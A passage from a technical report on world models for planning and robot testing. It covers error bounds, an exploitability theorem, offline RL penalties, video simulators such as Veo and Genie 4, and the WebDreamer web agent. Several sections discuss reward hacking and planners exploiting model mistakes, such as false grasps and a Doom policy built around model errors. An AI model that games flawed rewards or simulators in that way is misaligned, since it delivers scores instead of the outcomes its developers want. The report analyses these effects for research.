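The bound grows with roughly the square of the horizon because a longer horizon gives the model more chances to make a mistake and leaves more reward to misjudge after each one.

At long horizons the original bound becomes useless, because its proof in effect lets the model misplace a fresh δ of probability at every step until the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains. With an error of 1%, that is 90% after ten steps and 37% after 100. Their bound is

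|real value − predicted value| ≤ δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1))

For δ = 0.01, the two versions give:

| Effective horizon | Largest possible total | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

A simple case reaches the tight bound. A machine earns 1 point per step and never breaks, but the model gives it a 1% chance of breaking for good at each step. With γ = 0.99, the machine's real value is 100 and its predicted value is about 50. If the machine does have that 1% chance and the model leaves it out, the model overestimates the machine's value by the same amount.

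When a planner uses the model to choose a policy, the chosen policy can be worse than the best one by up to twice the error bound, because the model may underestimate the best policy's value by the full bound and overestimate the chosen policy's value by the same amount.

### When two models must disagree about which policy is better

A planner needs the right ranking more than it needs the right values. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by a reversed ranking. Write J(π) for the real value of policy π and Ĵ(π) for its value in the model. The model is exploitable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

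J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The main theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions. It states that a reversed pair must exist if three conditions hold:

- The set of policies contains an open set. This means that it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in the action probabilities.
- Neither the real environment nor the model is trivial, meaning that neither gives all the policies the same value.
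- The real environment and the model are not equivalent, meaning that they don't rank all the policies identically.

Two rankings can differ without reversing the order of any two policies, so the third condition does not assume the conclusion. For example, a coarse model might rate two policies as equally good when one is slightly better, but never rank a worse policy above a better one. The theorem rules out such a model on any large enough set of policies.

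The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. For each policy, one direction of change raises the real value fastest, and one raises the predicted value fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout an open set of policies, the two rankings must agree everywhere.

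Despite the paper's title, the theorem need not apply to an inaccurate model that ranks policies correctly. In one three-state example, the model used the real transition probabilities mixed with 30% uniform noise. It predicted the wrong probabilities but still ranked the policies being compared correctly.

Restricting the planner to good policies does not remove the reversals, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within some margin of the best one, however small the margin. But when the margin is small, a reversal does little harm. If every policy is within 0.1 points of the best, picking the wrong one loses at most 0.1 points.

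The theorem also doesn't cover a planner that compares a fixed list of plans, because a finite list contains no open set. The model may rank the whole list correctly, although the paper found no general condition that guarantees this. The theorem doesn't strictly cover most neural-network policies that act on images either. These networks have fewer parameters than the task has states, so they can represent only a thin slice of all possible policies, which contains no open set. Reversals can still occur in both cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

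### The relation to reward hacking

In reward hacking, a system scores highly on a measure that doesn't fully capture what its designers want. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues gave it a matching definition, under which two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives both results from one theorem about reversed values.

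Model exploitation always has a counterpart in reward hacking, because for every exploitable model one can construct a reward function that reverses the ranking of the same two policies in the real environment. The converse is false, as a task with two buttons shows. If one reward function rewards pressing the first button and another rewards pressing the second, they rank the policies in opposite orders. But neither reward depends on what happens after the press, so no error in predicting the next state could cause a reversal.

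For any finite set of policies, under mild conditions, there is always a reward function that ranks the policies differently from the true reward function without reversing any pair. The paper shows that world models have no such guarantee. Its counterexample uses three policies that have the same ranking under every possible model, so it is less worrying than it may sound.

### The safe horizon

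A tiny reversal rarely matters, so the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if π is actually better than π′ by more than ε points but the model scores π′ higher by more than ε points. The model's errors on the two policies then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one exceeds ε. If the simulation lemma bounds every error by ε, such a reversal is impossible.

Setting the tight bound equal to ε and solving for H gives the safe horizon, the longest effective horizon at which the guarantee holds:

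H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a tolerance of 1 point, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A worst-case error of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so making the model 100 times more accurate extends the allowed horizon only about ninefold.

The growth is this slow partly because the tolerance is a fixed number of points. One point is 9% of the largest possible total at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the tolerance is instead 10% of the largest possible total at every horizon, the same two errors allow horizons of about 12 and 1,112.

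The guarantee also permits larger losses than the tolerance suggests, because it rules out a reversal only when the gap between two policies is large both in reality and in the model. With a tolerance of 1 point, one policy could really be 1.9 points better while the model scores the other 0.05 points higher. The planner would then lose 1.9 points within the safe horizon.

Beyond the safe horizon, a large reversal is possible but not certain. The researchers calculated the actual reversals for two exploitable models with an effective horizon of 10, and the model with the larger worst-case error had a much smaller maximum reversal. Its error was 0.81, and its largest reversal was 0.66 points, compared with the formula's limit of 8.79. The other model had an error of 0.64, and its largest reversal was 4.35 points, compared with a limit of 8.52.

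The theorem therefore shows that a reversal exists, but not that it is large or that a planner will find it. Both policies may be so bad that no planner considers either. To learn whether search exploits a model in practice, researchers have to carry out the plans the search finds, as Liu and colleagues did in the ant maze.

### Why a good test result is not enough

Developers usually test a world model on recordings held out from its training data and report the average error. But the safe horizon depends on the worst error over all states and actions, which can be far larger.

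Suppose a model predicts 999 of 1,000 test transitions perfectly and gets one completely wrong. Its average error is 0.001, and with a tolerance of 1 point the formula would give a safe horizon of about 33. But the formula requires the worst-case error, which is 1, so the correct horizon is 2. Even a model that predicted all 1,000 transitions correctly could be wrong about an action that nobody recorded.

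A model's mistake on a rare transition matters little while the robot behaves as it did in the recordings. But if the mistake makes an action look rewarding, a planner may choose that action every time, so that a transition that made up 0.1% of the data becomes part of every plan. The planner can therefore cause distribution shift even when the world has not changed.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived a bound that uses the average error on recorded data and adds a term for this shift. With rewards of at most 1,

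real value ≥ predicted value − [2γ(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4ε_π/(1 − γ)]

Here ε_m is the model's average error under the policy that collected the data, and ε_π is the largest change in action probabilities between that policy and the new one. With γ = 0.9 and ε_m = 0.01, the real value can fall short of the prediction by at most 1.8 points if the policy stays the same. If the policy changes by 5 percentage points, that limit rises to 21.8 points, more than twice the largest total reward any policy can earn.

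The bound is so loose because it assumes that the model's predictions are useless for actions outside its data. To test how well models generalize in practice, Janner and colleagues trained several on different amounts of data from one policy, then kept improving the policy without retraining the models and measured the models' errors. The errors grew as the policy moved away from the data, but models with more training data were more accurate on the original policy's behaviour, and their errors grew more slowly.

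### The same total error, but different decisions

An average error can also mislead because it counts every part of the prediction equally. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) measured this effect in *Not All Errors Matter* by building models with the same total error in different places.

Their test was a computer game on an 8 × 8 grid. An agent has to pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the situation. Six matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a blinking light and two moving objects that have no effect on anything.

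The researchers made 48 models from the game's exact rules by adding noise after every predicted step, with separate noise settings for the relevant and irrelevant numbers. They also trained seven neural-network models. Every model used the same type of planner, which tried every action sequence up to a fixed depth. For the 48 noisy models, the depth was four steps, or 256 sequences. The planner scored each sequence's predicted end point with a table of exact values, so only errors in the relevant numbers could change its decisions.

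Wang and colleagues define decision-relevant prediction error as the average squared error over a rollout, counting only the relevant numbers:

error = (1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)²

H is the rollout length (ten steps), ŝₜⱼ is the predicted value of number j at step t, and sₜⱼ is its real value. The weight wⱼ depends on how much the best achievable result changes when number j changes, and it is zero for irrelevant numbers. Total error uses equal weights for all twelve numbers.

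| Model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant noise | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Very strong irrelevant noise | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| Moderate relevant noise | 0.059 | 0.077 | 85% |
| Strong relevant noise, slight irrelevant noise | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

The second and last models differ by less than 1% in total error, yet one succeeds 97% of the time and the other 37%. A useful error measure should have a rank correlation with success close to −1, because success should fall as error rises. Across all 55 models, the correlation was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error.

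Small relevant errors did no harm either, because the planner rounds every position to the nearest cell. Success stayed at 97% when the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.1 cells per step, but fell to 69% at 0.25 cells. Over four steps, independent errors of that size add up to about half a cell, which is enough to put the agent in the wrong cell. In a separate test of search depth, relevant noise did more harm the further ahead the planner looked.

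Relevance also depends on the task. In a second version of the game, the colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a deadly hazard. A model with noise on the colour succeeded 82% of the time in this version, down from 97% in the original. A model with noise on the blinking light stayed at 97%, even though its total error was slightly higher. A developer therefore can't certify a world model once and assume it will judge every future task equally well.

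These correlations exaggerate how well the new measure would work in practice. The researchers put the noise in the numbers the planner reads, so decision-relevant error was almost bound to track success in the 48 noisy models. Among the seven neural networks, both measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so neither reliably predicted it. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error, 0.011, succeeded only 4% of the time. It had learned to ignore the irrelevant numbers, and its rollouts then drifted into inputs unlike its training data.

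Another network failed because it mispredicted one event, picking up the key, which was rare in the 12,000 random moves it learned from. Its average errors were small, but at the moment of pickup it predicted 0.19 for the "carrying" variable, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. The door never opened in its rollouts, so every plan seemed to fail, and the agent never reached the goal.

Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate the relevance weights from data, as a developer without the exact rules would have to. They trained a network to predict values inside a learned model and measured how much its predictions changed when they altered each number. About 40% of the total weight fell on irrelevant numbers. An error measure using these weights had a correlation of −0.24 with success, no better than total error.

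A simple list of the six relevant numbers worked as well as the detailed weights, as long as the list excluded distractions. Adding just the colour weakened the correlation among the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45. An engineer may know that the position of a robot's gripper matters and the wallpaper doesn't, but nobody has a complete list of what matters in a kitchen. Value equivalence, the principle behind MuZero's training, removes the need for such a list by training the model on the values themselves.

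### Averaging over several models

One remedy is to train several models and compare their predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced a planner of this kind, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). Each network in the ensemble outputs a probability distribution over the next state to represent randomness in the world. Disagreement between the networks indicates a lack of data.

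PETS is a form of model-predictive control. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes a planner that simulates each candidate action sequence many times, drawing every next state from the networks' predictions, and scores the sequence by its predicted rewards.

Averaging the scores of several models reduces the overestimate that comes from picking the highest-scoring plan. If five models make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45 points. The winner among 100 equally good plans then scores about 1.1 points too high on average, compared with 2.5 for a single model. But models trained on the same data tend to make similar errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's score is still 1.9 points too high. Where the data contain nothing about an action,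 all the models may be wrong in the same way.

Chua and colleagues found that PETS matched the final performance of the best methods without a world model on several difficult simulated tasks. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it needed 8 times less experience than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times less than Proximal Policy Optimization, two standard methods. But PETS has to train several networks, and before each action it has to run many simulations for every candidate. Janner and colleagues later found that more complex bodies, such as the four-legged ant, caused problems for PETS.

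### Keeping rollouts short

Janner and colleagues built MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which trains a policy on very short imagined rollouts. The agent acts in the real environment, and an ensemble of models learns from the stored data. MBPO then picks stored situations at random, runs the current policy in the models for k steps from each, and trains the policy on the results. Sutton's Dyna is the case where k is 1.

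Starting from real situations separates the length of the rollout from the length of the task. A robot can practise the 900th step of a walk without first imagining the other 899. The bound for this method shows what the choice of k trades off. With rewards of at most 1, it simplifies to

shortfall ≤ 2 [H²γᵏε_π + Hkε′]

where ε′ is the model's average error under the new policy. The first term shrinks as rollouts get longer, because they show more of what the new policy does. The second term grows because the model has more chances to go wrong. With γ = 0.9 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is about 22 steps for a model error of 1% and about 7 steps for an error of 5%. At 10%, one imagined step is no better than none. The bound itself is too loose to predict performance, but it shows why a less accurate model calls for shorter rollouts.

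In the experiments, MBPO learned as much on the simulated ant in 300,000 real steps as Soft Actor-Critic learned in 3 million. Training Soft Actor-Critic harder on the real data alone did not close the gap, so much of the gain came from the imagined data. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, gradually lengthening the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps gave the best results, although single-step rollouts provided much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough to use but gave worse results, and at 500 steps the policy could not learn effectively.

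The researchers also looked for model exploitation by comparing the policy's predicted and real returns. On Hopper the two were closely correlated, and across the tasks the models tended to underestimate the real return. The opposite happened in the learned version of *Doom*, where the policy practised for entire games and could build its strategy around the model's mistakes.

Like Dreamer, MBPO needs a learned value estimate to account for everything after the rollout ends. It also needs real situations to start rollouts from, and it keeps collecting new ones during training. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) refines the method by adapting rollouts to where the model seems reliable, instead of using one length everywhere.

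### Penalizing unfamiliar actions

When a system has only recordings to learn from, it can't correct its mistakes with new experience. MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the general form:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u is the estimated uncertainty about the result of action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

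A short calculation shows why this can help. Suppose the penalty U for each plan is at least as large as the model's error on that plan. Let p be the plan with the best penalized score and b any other plan. Then

J(p) ≥ Ĵ(p) − U(p) ≥ Ĵ(b) − U(b) ≥ J(b) − 2U(b)

The penalized planner's choice can be worse in real value than any other plan by at most twice that other plan's penalty. If the model's error is at most 0.5 points on familiar plans and 5 points on unfamiliar ones, an ordinary planner could choose a plan 5.5 points worse than the best familiar one. With penalties of exactly those sizes, the planner's choice would be at most 1 point worse. *MOPO* (2020) proves a similar guarantee, that the learned policy does about as well as any policy that stays where the model's uncertainty is small.

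The guarantee requires a penalty that covers the model's error. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate this error without knowing the real environment. MOPO therefore relies on an estimate from an ensemble of networks. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original experiments tried only the largest amount of randomness that any network predicted. Later descriptions often present the estimate as disagreement between the networks instead.

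In the delivery robot example, the model predicts a total of 7.0 for the wet ramp and 4.4 for the corridor. Suppose the uncertainties are 4 and 0.2. With λ = 1, the penalized scores are 3.0 and 4.2, so the robot takes the corridor. With λ = 0.5, they are 5.0 and 4.3, so the robot drives up the ramp and slides back. On a dry day, the stronger penalty would leave the robot 2.6 points worse off. If the robot's sensors can't detect the water, the ramp looks just like the dry ramps in the training data, so the uncertainty is small and no reasonable penalty helps.

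A penalty that is too strong also keeps a system from using good behaviour in its data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO does well on standard benchmarks but often fails to reach expert performance, even when its data includes expert behaviour. The method has still spread to robotics. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the penalty with Proximal Policy Optimization to train policies for real robots.

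*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) describes a pessimistic model whose predicted score for any policy is approximately a lower limit on the policy's real performance. In this model, any action whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold leads to an artificial state that the agent can never leave. This rule is stricter than MOPO's penalty, which a large predicted reward can outweigh. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out the construction and notes that MOReL often gives the artificial state a large negative reward.

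In its original tests, MOReL matched or exceeded the best existing methods on widely used benchmarks for learning from recordings. Its worst-case guarantee is also provably the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. But *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that both MOPO and MOReL assume a known reward function. Neither method's original analysis covers a system that must also learn what counts as a good outcome.

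Both methods make the planner less likely to discover a good action that is missing from the recordings. Some exploration methods instead treat uncertain actions as promising, much like the bonus that helped Sutton's agent find the new shortcut in its maze. These methods need an environment where failed attempts do little harm.

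## Video models as test grounds for robots and cars

Most of the world models described so far cover one game or one robot. A video generator learns from footage of many different places and objects. If it can also show the results of a robot's movements, developers can test the robot in simulated kitchens instead of building real ones.

### Turning a video generator into a simulator

An ordinary video generator takes a text prompt or a first image and produces a plausible clip. If the prompt is "a robot arm picks up a cup", the clip will probably show the arm succeeding, because that is what the prompt describes. A simulator has to take the arm's movement as input and show the result, even if the gripper misses the cup.

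In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to simulate robots. Veo 2 generates video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The team trained it further on robot recordings, so that it takes the current camera image and a series of future robot poses and predicts the matching images. The robot has four cameras, and the model generates all four views as tiles of a single picture.

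During a test, the policy and the simulator take turns. The policy receives the generated images and outputs the next second of movement, and the simulator generates the images that follow. No real image enters after the first one, so nothing corrects an early mistake in the video. *WorldFoundry* (2026) defines a world model more strictly than this report does, requiring it to keep a persistent state, predict the effects of interventions and revise its state with new observations. The Veo test doesn't include this revision, because no real robot is moving and there is nothing to observe.

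Training on actions requires a record of those actions, which most video lacks. Nvidia's DreamDojo instead infers "latent actions" from what changes between frames. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, Nvidia first trained it on 44,000 hours of first-person video of people, then on data from a specific robot to match that robot's motor commands. Nvidia says a fast version runs at 10 frames per second and stays stable for over a minute.

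A predicted video also needs a score. In the Veo tests, people watched each clip and marked it as a success or a failure. A program can instead measure something in the generated images, such as how much of a target a block covers, or a vision-language model can score the clip. Automatic scoring saves labour but can add its own errors, such as counting a cup in front of the bowl as inside it.

Developers use these scores to choose a robot's next action or to compare whole policies before deployment. Choosing an action requires an accurate prediction of one particular situation, made quickly enough that the robot can wait for it. A comparison of policies averages over many episodes and can run overnight. Developers also use generated video as training data. This requires no score if a person provides the demonstrations, but the policy may learn errors in the video.

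### Eight robot policies in the Veo simulator

Real tests are slow because somebody has to supervise the robot and put every object back after each attempt. *DeltaWorld* (2026) adds that starting conditions are hard to keep the same, which makes comparisons between policies less fair.

The Gemini Robotics Team tested eight versions of one vision-language-action policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. They used 80 combinations of scenes and instructions, with some instructions rephrased, misspelled or in another language. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds. They compared the simulator with more than 1,600 real trials, including later tests in altered scenes.

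The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones. But the predicted rates were too low. A developer could have used them to pick the best policy, but not to find out how often it would succeed.

The team measured the ranking with the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy i, this metric takes the largest real gap |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| to any policy j that the simulator places on the wrong side of i. It then averages these gaps over all policies. Zero means a perfect ranking.

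Suppose three policies actually succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. It ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.1, so the measure is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.07. The correlation between predicted and real rates is still 0.84, although every prediction is at least 15 percentage points too low.

The real trials are imprecise too. A policy that succeeds half the time can easily score 11 percentage points too high or too low over 80 attempts, which are therefore too few to rank nearly equal policies.

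The team also tested unfamiliar scenes. They used an image editor to alter the overhead camera's picture, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. Another version of Veo filled in the other three camera views. The team then rebuilt these scenes with real objects and compared five policies.

For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, the simulator predicted that soft toys would reduce success the least, a new background would reduce it more, and a new object would reduce it the most. Results from real trials largely matched this prediction, with a rank violation of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86, though the correlation is based on only a handful of conditions. The predicted success rates were again too low. The simulator compared policies well when the scene had a new background or soft toys. All the policies did badly with new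 objects, so there was little difference between them to detect.

The clips also showed why a policy failed. When the instruction named an unfamiliar pink brush, the policy reached for a banana. A developer can respond by collecting more varied training data, even if the predicted success rate is wrong.

### Why the ranking can be right when the predictions are wrong

As with plans, a simulator can rank policies correctly if it makes similar errors on all of them. Suppose it turns 40% of real successes into failures, perhaps because generated objects slip out of the gripper. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time in reality then scores 42%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 30%. But if the weaker policy has a firmer grip that the simulator predicts correctly, it scores 50% and ranks above the better one. The eight policies in the Veo tests were versions of the same model, so the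 simulator probably made similar errors on all of them. That makes ranking them easier than ranking a new robot design against an old one.

Model exploitation is also less of a risk when testing a finished policy than when planning, because the policy learned its behaviour elsewhere and did not search the simulator for actions that score well. Some of the risk returns when developers pick the highest-scoring policy, whose score is likely to be an overestimate.

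### A smaller simulator that runs for minutes

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, built much smaller video models for particular tasks. For each real task, they recorded about 600 short episodes of a robot moving objects. Recording them takes one person about six hours. The model for grasping a mug is 176 megabytes.

The model predicts in latent space. During training, the researchers added a little noise to the past images to prepare the model for its own imperfect predictions in a rollout. The model can run for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card, which is evidence of stability, but the researchers measured its accuracy against recorded video over only 19.2 seconds.

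They then tested four types of policy, including partly trained versions, on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping small pieces into a tray. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements in the simulator and on the real robot.

The correlations between simulated and real scores were 0.86, 0.85, 0.89 and 0.99 for the four tasks. In every task except pushing the block, the simulator's scores tended to be slightly too high, the opposite of the Veo result. Wang and colleagues therefore claim only that a policy with a much higher score in the simulator will probably also do better in reality.

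Two features of the test made high correlations easier to achieve. The test included partly trained policies, which can be much worse than finished ones, and a wide spread of scores raises a correlation even if the simulator can't tell the best few policies apart. The starting arrangements also came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data, so the study does not show how well the simulator ranks policies in new surroundings.

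The researchers also used the simulator to produce training data. A person steered a simulated robot through each task, without a real mug or plate, and the policies learned from 100 such demonstrations. The table compares their average scores on real robots with those of policies trained on 100 real demonstrations.

| Policy | Simulated demonstrations | Real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
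| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

The researchers call the two kinds of data comparable, which is fair for the first two policies, but π0.5 scored almost 16 points lower with simulated data. Each task's real-world result came from only ten trials, so small differences mean little. Because a person chose the actions here, the result does not show that a policy could safely practise by trial and error in the same simulator.

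### Does better-looking video help?

In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested video models as judges of the next action. In each test, a policy proposed several plans and a video model simulated them within the planning loop.

The video models accept different inputs, so the researchers wrote a translator that turns an action such as "move forward" into a phrase for a model that takes text, or into a camera movement of 0.2 metres for one that takes a path. The tests included recognizing a partly hidden object, navigating to the place shown in a photograph and handling objects with a robot arm. All ran in hand-built simulators, so the study has no results from real robots.

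The table shows success rates when a vision-language model proposed the plans. "Adapted" means the researchers trained the video model further on recordings with actions. Stable Video Diffusion has 1.5 billion parameters and Wan2.1 has 14 billion.

| Video model | Recognition | Navigation | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 44.5% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 57.7% | 40.3% | 44.0% |
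| Stable Video Diffusion, adapted | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Wan2.1 | 58.3% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| Wan2.1, adapted | 62.6% | 45.1% | – |

Without adaptation, Wan2.1 made attractive clips but was hardly better than the much smaller model at recognition and was worse at navigation. Adaptation helped both. Some unadapted models did not show the requested action and instead produced movement common in web videos.

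The researchers scored visual quality with two programs that predict how much people will like an image. They scored what they call controllability by how closely the predicted view resembled the view that the action produced. Success rose with controllability, while high visual quality did not guarantee success. This suggests that accuracy matters more than beauty for planning, much as decision-relevant error predicted success better than total error in the grid game. An exception was Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that takes text prompts and had no adaptation, which had the best recognition result, 64.8%.

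More simulation also raised the success rate, from 53.4% to 61.0% when adapted Stable Video Diffusion made an average of 11 predictions per recognition episode instead of three.

Handling objects was harder. The best result with a robot arm was 46.5%, four more successes in 200 episodes than the policy achieved without a video model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects and the motion of a robot arm are harder to predict than a change of viewpoint. A weaker policy improved from 24.0% to 44.7%, but this only brought it level with the vision-language model working alone.

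### Genie 4 and the Waymo World Model

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that a user can explore in real time. Genie 3 appeared in August 2025. Google said in a later talk that Genie 3's worlds stay consistent for around a minute, according to TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*. Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026, and The Indian Express reports that it doubles this to two minutes.

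Google DeepMind states on its product page for *Genie 4* that the model supports "a few minutes of continuous interaction". Details can drift and objects can fail to persist, especially in longer sessions, after several complex edits or when the user moves around. Interactions between several independent agents remain difficult, and the model cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. The company does not list physical contact among the model's limitations. It advertises worlds in which objects collide, but gives no measurements of how closely those collisions match real ones.

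DeepMind has tried Genie 4 with its robotics models. In the example on its page, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan and sends each step to Genie as a text caption while the simulation runs. The resulting video can show what a plan would look like, but it provides little evidence that a real arm could carry it out, because a caption such as "the robot picks up the pipette" already gives the outcome. A test of the arm's control would have to give the simulator the arm's actual movements, as the Veo tests did.

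The self-driving company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a world model for driving, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, which cites Wikipedia. The Waymo World Model generates driving scenes for testing, including some its cars would rarely encounter. A model that starts from a general video generator can draw on footage from far beyond Waymo's own roads, so it could show an elephant on a motorway, for example. The Genie researchers mainly have robotics and disaster simulation in mind, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, an interview with two members of the team.

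A simulator can produce a convincing elephant and still be wrong about how well the car drives. To check its results, Waymo or an outside group could recreate recorded drives, let the driving software steer in the simulator, and compare its braking and near misses with those on the road. That is possible for ordinary traffic, but hardly any real drives include an elephant, and the result may also depend on how other drivers react. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that simulations with several agents were not yet reliable in Genie 3. Waymo's specialized version may handle traffic better, but only comparisons with real driving can show whether it does.

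### Failures and unusual contact

Developers can test a robot's everyday behaviour on the robot itself, so they need a simulator most for events that are too dangerous or too rare to stage. Recordings contain these events least often. Robot data consist largely of skilled demonstrations, in which people avoid dropping things. A video model trained mainly on successful grasps may show an object rising with the gripper even when the grasp missed, as in the false grasps that RP1 learned to exploit.

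The Gemini Robotics Team used its Veo simulator to look for dangerous robot behaviour. The team generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, and another AI model kept only those in which the danger depended on both the picture and the words. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the simulated robot touched the hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!" In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team repeated such scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

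Finding these failures required the video model to show only where the policy would move the arms, not how hard the gripper would press on the hand or whether the laptop's screen would crack. The Veo simulator was weakest at this kind of contact, particularly with small objects. In one clip, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

Real tests can confirm the dangers a simulator predicts, but finding the ones it misses is much harder. Suppose a policy is unsafe in 10 of 1,000 scenes, and the simulator flags eight of those along with 5% of the safe ones. Testers can find the eight by staging about 58 flagged scenes. The other two are among some 942 unflagged scenes, and testers who staged those in random order would need over 300 trials, on average, to find the first.

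Robot developers can reduce this gap by deliberately recording clumsy attempts, such as dropping a plastic cup a thousand times. Pandya's experiment with random variations on human demonstrations showed how much such data can improve a model's ranking of plans, and the Gemini Robotics Team expects more varied recordings of contact to make its simulator more accurate. Developers of self-driving cars can't collect a thousand collisions with pedestrians in the same way, so a driving simulator has to extrapolate from milder events, and developers can check its predictions only against the few accidents that have happened.

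## Language models that predict websites and software

A web agent is a program that carries out tasks in a browser by clicking and typing. Most web agents use a large language model to pick each action from the current page. Some actions are hard to undo, such as submitting an order or changing a privacy setting, so it would help to know the result of a click in advance. A sentence or two can usually describe what a click changes, so the prediction can be text instead of video, and language models have learned from text about many websites.

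### One shopping task in WebDreamer

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built WebDreamer, a planner that uses language models to propose actions, predict their results and score them. In their example, OpenAI's model GPT-4o does all three jobs on a shopping site:

1. GPT-4o receives the user's request and a screenshot of the page, and suggests several actions. It then drops any that are unlikely to help. The remaining candidates are to click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box.
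2. For each candidate, GPT-4o writes a short description of how the page would change. To look two steps ahead, it also imagines a next action on the predicted page and describes that result.
3. GPT-4o rates each predicted sequence as 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 if it is wrong. WebDreamer repeats the predictions and ratings and takes the average. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, which is what three ratings of 1 and two of 0.5 would give.
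4. WebDreamer clicks "Electronics", loads the real page and starts again.

This is model-predictive control with written descriptions in place of latent states.

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent, which acts without search, and with tree search, which clicks through several paths on the site itself and goes back when one looks bad. To go back, it resets the site and repeats its earlier clicks, which is possible only on a test copy. Tree search could therefore run on VisualWebArena, a benchmark with copies of three websites, but not on the two benchmarks that use real websites.

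| Benchmark | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | 17.6% | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | 26.0% | 37.0% | – |
| Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) | 20.2% | 25.0% | – |

The paper also gives 23.6% for WebDreamer's first result, but its figures for the three individual sites fit 23.2%. The gain on Mind2Web-Live is only five tasks.

On VisualWebArena's shopping site, the reactive agent took 88 seconds per task, WebDreamer 179 and tree search 786. The reactive agent and WebDreamer both averaged 4.5 real actions per task, while tree search averaged 11.4.

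WebDreamer's advantage over the reactive agent depended largely on its predictions. When GPT-4o rated the candidate actions without them, the planner did only slightly better than the reactive agent. The quality of the predictor also mattered. With either of two Qwen models as the predictor, used without further training, WebDreamer did slightly worse than the reactive agent on Mind2Web-Live.

### Why looking further ahead did not help

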